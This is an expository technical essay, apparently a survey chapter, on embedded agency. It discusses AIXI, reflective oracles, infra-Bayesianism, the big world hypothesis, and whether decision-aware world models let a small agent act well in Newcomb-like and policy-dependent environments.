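The accompanying guarantee requires the model to be accurate only along the path of a good policy, but it is weak for long tasks. It bounds the loss by 6V_max/(1 − γ)² times the model's average error on that path. For γ = 0.99, the average error must be below 1 in 60,000 for this bound to fall below V_max, the largest possible return.

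## Agents that are part of the environment they model

If tests show that a dynamics model is misspecified, the agent can look for a richer model class. An embedded agent, which is part of the environment it models, can never finish this search, because a full description of the environment would have to include the agent, its predictions, and other agents' predictions about it.

### Agents outside and inside the environment

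*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same kind of parts, and acts on it without a controller in between. She also has to reason about herself.

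Most reinforcement learning theory describes agents like Alexei. The purest example is AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer program can implement AIXI exactly, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that no event in the environment can overwrite its policy.

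### Size, self-reference and other agents

Suppose a robot with a million bits of memory works in a building with ten lamps. The building's state includes both the lamps and the robot's memory, so recording it takes at least a million and ten bits, which is more than the robot has. Adding memory to the robot enlarges the building's state by the same amount. This size problem resembles ordinary misspecification because the building follows the same rules whichever model the robot chooses, and more memory allows a better approximation.

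An agent smaller than its environment may still be able to represent the true model. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent could know the exact laws of physics and the initial conditions, yet be unable to work out most of their consequences. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) argues that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis that is more complex to compute than the agent itself. A reader objected that an agent may not need to compute a hypothesis to learn that it is true. Suppose an unknown function returns the size of either the largest set of mutually connected points in a network or the largest set of mutually unconnected ones. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but an agent can identify the function by querying it once on a network in which all n points are connected to each other, because the first function would return n and the second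 would return 1. A reply called such cases contrived, because no class of hypotheses that is feasible to specify and learn is likely to contain an exact description of the universe.

With self-reference, the model changes the behaviour it predicts. Suppose a guard robot tries to be unpredictable by taking whichever of two corridors its model gives a lower probability of being chosen. If the model gives the left corridor a probability of 0.7, the robot goes right, and if the probability is 0.3, the robot goes left. Every forecast except 0.5 is wrong, and 0.5 is right only if the robot breaks the tie by tossing a coin. Better fitting does not help, because each new forecast changes the behaviour the model was fitted to.

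Even an accurate self-model can disrupt planning. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10. If the agent already knows that it will take the $5, taking the $10 has probability zero, so the expected payoff of taking the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. Worse, an agent that plans by searching for logical proofs may prove that taking the $10 would yield nothing and therefore take the $5. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true.

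Other agents that model the agent cause a further problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates it with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any belief about these policies is itself one of them, so each player's class contains the other's true policy. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class. In ordinary misspecification, enlarging the class can only bring it closer to the truth, but here it also changes how the players behave, so their true policies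 fall outside the class.

### What a prior that includes the truth guarantees

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability w(h) for each hypothesis h and predicts with a weighted mixture of them all. The mixture gives any sequence of observations e a probability of at least w(h) · h(e), since the other hypotheses can only add to it. Taking logarithms,

total log loss of the agent ≤ total log loss of h + ln(1/w(h))

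If the agent assigns the true hypothesis a prior probability of one in a thousand, its expected excess loss over its lifetime is at most 6.9 nats. Its expected divergence from the truth can therefore exceed 0.01 nats on at most 690 steps. This means its predictions become accurate for the policy it follows, but they may stay wrong about actions it never takes.

If the class does not contain the true hypothesis, the bound still holds for every hypothesis in the class, but it only guarantees that the agent will predict about as well as the best of them. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent's beliefs may then oscillate forever, its probabilities may be miscalibrated, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may be bad.

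In Gelb's example, a coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. An agent that assumes independent tosses with an unknown bias estimates the chance of heads at about two thirds after seven tosses, just before eight tails in a row. Its estimate keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, and each swing takes twice as long as the last. If the agent considers only these two biases and starts out treating them as equally likely, it favours the heads-biased coin by about 2,000 to 1 after 31 tosses and the tails-biased coin by about 2 million to 1 after 63.

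Accurate prediction does not guarantee good actions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI's prediction bound holds without assuming realizability, but the known results on the quality of its actions assume it.

### Reflective oracles

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that includes the best responses of agents that reason about that same class. Having two agents simulate each other does not solve it, because the simulations never finish.

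Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Given a program and a number p, it answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if the program outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise, it may answer at random. The guard robot's program queries the oracle on whether the robot is more likely to go left, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle can be consistent only if it answers yes half the time and no half the time, so the robot goes left half the time.

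Their class contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute. The Bayesian mixture of these environments is also in the class. To choose between two actions, an agent asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ · (value of the first action − value of the second)

The agent takes the first action if the oracle's answer is yes. The agent is thus itself a program with access to the oracle, so other agents of the same kind can include it in their hypotheses.

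A grain of truth is not enough for good play when the agents do not know the game. In matching pennies, player 1 wins a round if the two coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads. Player 2 wins only a third of the rounds, although playing the opposite of player 1's pattern would win them all. But if player 2's prior assigns high probability to receiving zero reward forever after playing tails, player 2 never tries it. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The agents then explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

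The reflective-oracle approach handles self-reference and other agents, but it doesn't address the problem that an agent is smaller than its environment, because it assumes unlimited computing power. An algorithm can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely, but the user never knows how close the current answer is.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In the 2016 construction, an agent's hypotheses describe how the environment responds to its actions but do not include its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same tools to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of such agents. In this theory, each hypothesis is a "universe" that contains both the agent and its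 environment, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

An agent that models itself as part of its environment can treat its own choice as evidence about what other agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent of its own always defects. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability c expects 3c from cooperating and c + 5(1 − c) from defecting, so it cooperates if c is above 5/7. This reasoning is invalid under causal decision theory, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues defend it for embedded agents and show that it follows from a prior favouring short programs, since a universe with two similar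 agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

If the prior contains a grain of truth, these agents converge to a state in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to that agent's beliefs. The theory again relies on reflective oracles to ensure a grain of truth for a class that includes all computable universes. Like the 2016 work, it addresses self-reference and other agents by removing the limit on the agent's size.

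### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism starts from the problem that an environment can be too large for an agent to represent in full. Vanessa Kosoy originated most of its ideas, and Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) set out the first version. The agent may still be able to learn some of the environment's properties, such as "every other bit is a 0". An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of probability distributions, in this case all those in which every other bit is 0. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. It values each policy by its expected reward under the worst member for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest value.

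Gelb shows how this can protect an agent from a better-informed opponent. Omega asks Bob one of two yes-no questions, and the answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob can decline or bet on his answer. If he bets, he wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Bob assumes that the choice of question is independent of his answers, so he bets. But Omega can predict both Bob's answers and the truth, and asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses $0.475 per round on average. An infra-Bayesian agent whose hypothesis allows Omega to choose the question in any way declines, because every way of betting loses money in the worst case.

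Learning requires more than discarding the distributions that observations rule out. Diffractor's example has two possible environments. In each, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". The first environment pays 1 for naming the side shown and 0 otherwise. The second pays 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever the agent says. If it shows heads, the second pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". Suppose the agent says "tails" whenever it sees tails. After it sees heads, both answers have a worst-case reward of 0, so the agent seems to have no reason to prefer either. But before the toss, a plan to say "tails" on heads guaranteed an expected reward of at least 0.5, while a plan to say "heads" guaranteed only 0.25. To stay consistent with its earlier plan, the agent has to keep a record of the reward it expected from the outcome that did not happen.

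Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved how fast such an agent can learn. A model assigns each action a set of distributions. At each step, the environment may pick any distribution in the set, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. Regret is the shortfall from the reward that the best action guarantees under a true model. In tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret after T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore goes to zero, whereas the bound of Jin and colleagues for approximately linear dynamics leaves a constant loss per episode.

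The theory replaces realizability with the weaker assumption that the class contains a true partial description of the environment. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward, so the bound is useful only if the class contains a true and informative hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient, which is a serious limitation for a theory motivated by the agent's small size.

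Infra-Bayesianism also covers other agents in the environment, including those that predict the agent's policy. Each environment in the set can contain a fixed prediction and give the highest possible reward if the agent acts differently from it. The worst case is then always an environment whose prediction is correct. The theory avoids self-reference by leaving unspecified whatever the agent cannot predict, but Appel and Kosoy's framework still separates the agent's actions from its observations.

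In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, for small problems without states. In their main test, one of two slot machines pays out more often, but in "risky" worlds it occasionally loses the player 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian agent with the right prior. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a prior probability of 1% had a median regret of about 610. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median regret to 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

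The Bayesian agent's hypotheses included the true world, so this experiment tests a bad prior rather than a misspecified model. Assigning the true world a prior probability of 1% limits the agent's excess prediction loss to 4.6 nats, but it does not limit the loss of reward when a single mistake reduces the reward by 1,000.

### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". According to Amii (2023), an Alberta research institute where Javed presented the idea, such an agent cannot represent the optimal value function or policy even with infinite data. Javed therefore favours algorithms that use little computation and never stop learning.

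Suppose an agent can remember only one digit and passes through many rooms, staying 1,000 steps in each. Each room has its own one-digit door code. The best fixed digit opens about a tenth of the doors, while an agent that relearns the code in each room needs at most ten tries. The codes never change, but *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) observes that the world appears non-stationary to an agent with limited capacity.

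The hypothesis concerns only size, and it is an empirical claim about which problems matter. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts it with the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that large models converge on a shared representation of reality. If the platonic representation hypothesis is right, training in simulation may eventually prepare an agent for the real world without further learning.

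*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the agent's limits from its being part of the environment. The environment can run any program and follows the same local rule everywhere, like Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. An agent is a pattern in a finite region of the grid, so the environment stays larger however much the agent grows.

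They propose that such an agent should maximise "interactivity":

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour given past behaviour)

An agent's interactivity is high if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. This is not computable in general, so a practical agent uses prediction errors instead, comparing a predictor that keeps learning with a frozen copy. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity and that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. In a test where agents observed only their own actions, deep linear networks sustained interactivity, with larger networks reaching higher levels, but interactivity collapsed in networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity.

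The agent must keep learning partly because its objective is interactivity. If the predictor stops changing, it is identical to its frozen copy, and the measured interactivity is zero by definition. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent maximising ordinary reward must keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues only speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity can also learn behaviour that earns high reward.

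## Whether decision-aware models solve the embedded agent's problem

Reflective oracles and infra-Bayesianism change how an agent forms its beliefs. Decision-aware models suggest a cheaper answer, which is that an agent too small to model its world may not have to. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, call such models "perhaps unavoidable" for a limited agent in an overwhelmingly complex environment. The argument can be laid out in five steps:

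1. An embedded agent cannot represent its whole world.
2. It needs only a model that leads to good decisions.
3. Such a model can be far smaller than the world.
4. The agent can learn this model from its own experience.
5. Non-realizability is therefore no obstacle to acting well.

No theorem proves the whole argument. Step 1 follows from the agent being smaller than its world, but steps 2 to 4 are open to doubt.

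### Trading capacity against value

Arumugam and Van Roy give the argument its most precise support. They study tasks that restart after H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. Their agent has a prior over possible environments, and in each episode it does the following:

1. Find a rule that turns every possible environment into a simplified model. The rule must keep as little information as possible while holding the expected distortion below a limit D.
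2. Draw an environment from the agent's current beliefs and simplify it with this rule.
3. Follow the policy that is optimal in the simplified model, then update the beliefs.

Distortion is the square of the largest difference between the environment's Bellman updates and the simplified model's, over all states and a chosen set of policies and functions. When the distortion limit D is 0, the model and the environment are value equivalent. A larger D allows a cruder model.

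If the agent can retain only R nats of information about the environment, its expected loss per episode, averaged over K episodes, is at most

√(ΓR/K) + 2H√D(R)

Here D(R) is the lowest expected distortion achievable with R nats under the prior, and Γ is an upper limit on the ratio of an episode's squared expected loss to the information gained in it. The first term comes from having to learn the simplified model and vanishes as K grows, while the second comes from the simplification and remains. For example, with H = 10, Γ = 100 and R = 1,000, the first term is 1, out of a maximum return of 10, after 100,000 episodes. If √D(R) is 0.025, the second term adds 0.5.

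This is a theorem, but it assumes a finite Γ, which Arumugam and Van Roy leave to future work.

They illustrate the idea with an agent that plays N games at once, using the same actions in all of them. The reward from game n is at most 1/n per step, so the agent can supposedly ignore the later games. But 1/n falls too slowly for that, because games 1,001 to 1,000,000 could together add 6.9 per step, nearly as much as the first thousand. The example works with a limit of 1/2ⁿ, since all games after the tenth together add less than 0.001 per step.

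An embedded agent would have trouble with the second step of the algorithm, where the agent draws a complete environment from its beliefs. The capacity limit applies only to the simplified model, not to the beliefs the agent uses to choose it. The bound also averages over the prior, so it assumes that the prior covers the real environment. An agent that satisfies step 1 of the argument therefore could not run this algorithm as written. The theorem shows that a small model can be good enough, but it does not show that a small agent can find such a model.

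### A small agent in a large environment

The agent in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) avoids this difficulty because it has no beliefs about environments. It compresses its history into one of S states by a fixed rule and runs Q-learning on a table with one entry per state and action. A bonus for rarely tried entries makes it explore, and it plans further ahead as its experience grows. The next observation may depend in any way on the whole history.

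Their regret bound over T steps is

(120√(S·A·ln(2T²)) + 5τ)·T^(4/5) + 4Δ·T + terms that grow more slowly

- A is the number of actions.
- τ is the averaging time of the best policy that uses only the agent's state. From any history, this policy's average reward over T steps is within τ/T of its long-run average.
- Δ is the distortion, the largest difference in optimal action value between two histories that leave the agent in the same state. It covers all planning horizons of at least τ.

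The bound does not include the number of environment states. The loss per step settles at 4Δ or less, and in some environments no policy that uses only the agent's state can lose less than Δ.

This is the strongest theorem in favour of the argument, and it holds without realizability. But with two agent states, two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the first term of its bound exceeds the largest possible loss for about the first 40 quadrillion steps. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds tend to be very weak.

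In an example set at a service station, each customer pays $1. Slow service costs the station nothing and finishes with probability one half at each step, while fast service costs $0.50 and takes one step. If the last dozen customers each waited only one step, a new customer arrives at every step. If any of them waited longer, a new one arrives in only about one step in ten. The agent's state records only whether a customer is present. Always choosing fast service earns $0.50 per step, and always choosing slow service earns about $0.09. Two simpler agents never gave up slow service. One assumed a fixed arrival rate, and the other tried small increases in fast service. A Q-learning agent eventually did much better, although it could not remember the last dozen customers.

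The bound is too loose to explain this success. One slow service reduces arrivals until another dozen customers have come, which costs about $50 in later profit. So two histories that look the same to the agent can differ in value by about $50, and the bound allows a loss of about $200 per step. The experiment is encouraging evidence that small agents can cope with large environments, but its agent is model-free, so the experiment supports decision-aware models only by analogy.

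### Good decisions for which goals

Whether a model leads to good decisions depends on the tasks it is used for. The battery model that always predicted a charge of 60% led to good decisions under one reward but not under another. The more goals an agent has to serve, the fewer errors its model can contain without leading to bad decisions.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this. They consider agents that receive a goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, possibly with alternatives, and that achieve every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. From the choices of such an agent, anyone can work out each transition probability P to within

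√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof estimates a transition probability from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose that moving down from a certain cell succeeds with probability 0.5. The agent must try the move 100 times, and before starting it presses one of two buttons to choose its goal, either at most k successes or more than k. It can't influence the outcomes, so its best choice is the likelier goal. An agent that knows the probability switches goals when k is near 50, so the probability can be estimated from the switching point. For δ = 0.1, the error in the estimate is at most 0.075 with n = 101 and 0.0075 with n = 10,001.

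The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules, in which every state is reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to partly observed environments and to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half. Richens and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, so the bound gave no guarantee, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

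Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their theorem implies that an embedded agent that cannot hold accurate transition probabilities in any form cannot be competent at all of these goals. This restricts step 2 to agents with a narrow range of goals but does not refute it.

The restriction is looser than it first appears. An accurate model can be small, because a few rules can generate a huge table of transitions. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents need no model if their goals depend only on the immediate result of their first action. And the bound barely constrains rare transitions. For P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the permitted error is almost five times P, so a competent agent may know nothing about a transition that happens once in a thousand attempts.

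An agent could also divide the work among several models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that different models may represent different parts of the world, each at the level of abstraction its use requires. That helps if the agent faces one kind of goal at a time, but all the models together still have to fit inside the agent.

### Whether a small enough model exists

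The bound of Arumugam and Van Roy limits how much an agent loses for a given D(R), but D(R) is not guaranteed to be small. In the example with many games, a little capacity captures most of the value because value declines quickly from one game to the next. Suppose instead that an agent earns a reward of 1 for opening a safe with a 40-digit code and gets one attempt per episode. An agent that can store 39 digits opens the safe a tenth of the time, and one that can store 38 opens it a hundredth of the time, so even a small shortfall in capacity loses most of the value.

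Step 3 is therefore a claim about the environment, and it may be false. It also requires a weaker form of realizability, in which the model class must contain a model good enough for the agent's decisions. When both slot machines paid on the same terms, no single success probability led to both right decisions, whatever the loss. Arumugam and Van Roy meet the same problem when they extend their method to models with fewer states than the environment, and they have to assume that the class contains a model with low enough distortion.

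### What the agent's experience must provide

Decision-aware training suits an embedded agent very well in one respect, which is that its targets are real rewards and returns. The agent doesn't have to compute these itself, so it can correct its errors using an environment that it could never simulate. Richens and colleagues recall Rodney Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model.

But the agent gets targets only for the actions it takes. If reward is rare, as in the tree with one rewarding leaf, the returns contain no information about where to look. The agent also needs similar situations to recur so that it can average out chance. An embedded agent never meets exactly the same situation twice, because its memory is part of the world's state and keeps changing. Its encoding therefore has to group situations that differ only in unimportant ways, and the agent has to learn which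 differences are important from the same returns.

All the positive results also assume, in some form, that mistakes are recoverable. Arumugam and Van Roy restart the environment after every H steps. Dong and colleagues require the averaging time τ to hold from every history, so a single inescapable trap that lowers the best policy's average makes τ infinite. Richens and colleagues require every state to be reachable from every other. A robot that drives off a loading dock cannot use the target it gets from the fall, however informative that target is.

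These conditions also apply to maximum likelihood training, which needs data from the relevant states. However, decision-aware training is at some disadvantage when rewards are rare, and adding self-prediction losses partly offsets this.

### When the world responds to the policy

The Bellman operator does not account for how the agent chose an action. If the environment contains a predictor or a copy of the agent, the same action can have different results depending on the policy that produced it.

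The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor fills the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which the transparent box adds 5, and the opaque box contains 10 with probability equal to the policy's probability of taking only the opaque box.

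| Policy | Average reward when taking one box | Average reward when taking both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Each half the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Always both boxes | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both boxes looks better by 5, yet the policy that always does so earns the least. Bell and colleagues proved that if a model-free agent learns accurate action values and comes to act on them, it can settle only on a policy whose actions are all optimal given that policy. Here the only such policy is to take both boxes. By the same reasoning, a planner whose model predicts rewards from its own latest data would also take both boxes.

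A good decision-aware model exists in this case. It assigns 10 to taking one box and 5 to taking both, which gives every policy its true value, so it is proper value equivalent. To learn this model, the agent would have to run whole policies, with the predictor responding to each, and compare their returns. It cannot learn the model by matching the rewards of individual actions.

In other cases no such model exists. Bell and colleagues also describe a man who must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo while Death, who can predict his policy, waits in one of the cities. Surviving is worth 10. If he stays with probability x, his expected reward is 20x(1 − x), which is 0 if he always stays or always flees and 5 if he tosses a coin. A model with a fixed reward for each action values the coin toss at the average of the two certain choices, so if it values those correctly, it values the coin toss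 at 0. Therefore no ordinary model, whatever its capacity, is value equivalent for all three policies, even though the problem has only one state and two actions.

A copy of the agent causes a similar problem. Suppose the agent and its copy each earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. If both always choose b, either one earns 0 whenever it tries a alone, and a model fitted to these records predicts a higher reward for b. The agent never observes that changing its policy would also change its copy's policy, so that both would earn 2. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) goes further, with an environment that stores a copy of the agent and checks at each step what it would do if all past rewards had been 0, so the environment's response depends on the agent's behaviour in a history that never happened.

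The theorem of Dong and colleagues has the same problem. Their environment can respond to the whole history, which a predictor could use to simulate the agent. But regret then compares the agent with other policies that face forecasts of the original agent. An agent can therefore have low regret and still get less reward than a different agent would have in its place.

### What a weaker assumption is worth

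Decision-aware models replace realizability with a weaker assumption, which is real progress. The true model is always value equivalent, so a class that meets the old condition also meets the new one, and many small classes meet only the new one. A defender of these models can also correctly say that no agent learns without assumptions, so it is unfair to reject a method for having some. But this reply concedes that step 5 is too strong. Non-realizability remains an obstacle whenever the weaker assumption fails, and the agent usually cannot check in advance whether that assumption holds.

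Infra-Bayesian hypotheses describe only part of the world. A true partial description stays true when the agent's goals change, whereas a value-equivalent model may stop being useful. The partial description can also be small, provided that it is still informative. It is less clear whether such hypotheses help the agent learn. In one test by Aryal and colleagues, two slot machines have success probabilities that may change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.4, and would not switch even if the first kept paying more.

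Infra-Bayesianism's clearest advantage is in environments that contain a predictor, because its hypotheses can depend on the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues tested an agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one. Taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly at every accuracy tested. However, it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Decision-aware models have algorithms that work on large tasks, which infra-Bayesianism lacks, but they don't account for policy-dependent environments.

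### A verdict on size, self-reference and other agents

Decision-aware models reduce, but do not remove, the problem that an embedded agent is smaller than the world it models. They help when the agent has few goals, can simplify its world with little loss of value, and can recover from its mistakes. Many engineering tasks meet these conditions, but an agent that has to be competent at whatever goal it receives does not.

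Decision-aware models do not solve the problem of self-reference. In the Damascus example, the agent fails even with only two actions and a model that fits perfectly, so the failure comes from the form of the model rather than its accuracy or training loss. An agent can sometimes do better by comparing the returns of whole policies, but it then gives up the step-by-step lookahead that makes a dynamics model useful.

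Whether a decision-aware model can handle other agents depends on what they respond to. A driver who brakes when a car pulls out is part of the environment, and the model can include the braking and leave out the driver's reasons. A driver who cuts in front of a certain make of self-driving car, having learned that it always gives way, is responding to the car's policy. Bell and colleagues cite reports of this behavior and consider policy-dependent responses common where AI systems interact with other agents, though they expect most real situations to be only partly policy-dependent. The world's size relative to the agent may therefore be the larger problem in practice today. But the two problems are connected because, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, a world much larger than the agent has room for copies of it. As more agents of the same design share a world, solving only the problem of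 size will address a smaller share of the difficulties they face.
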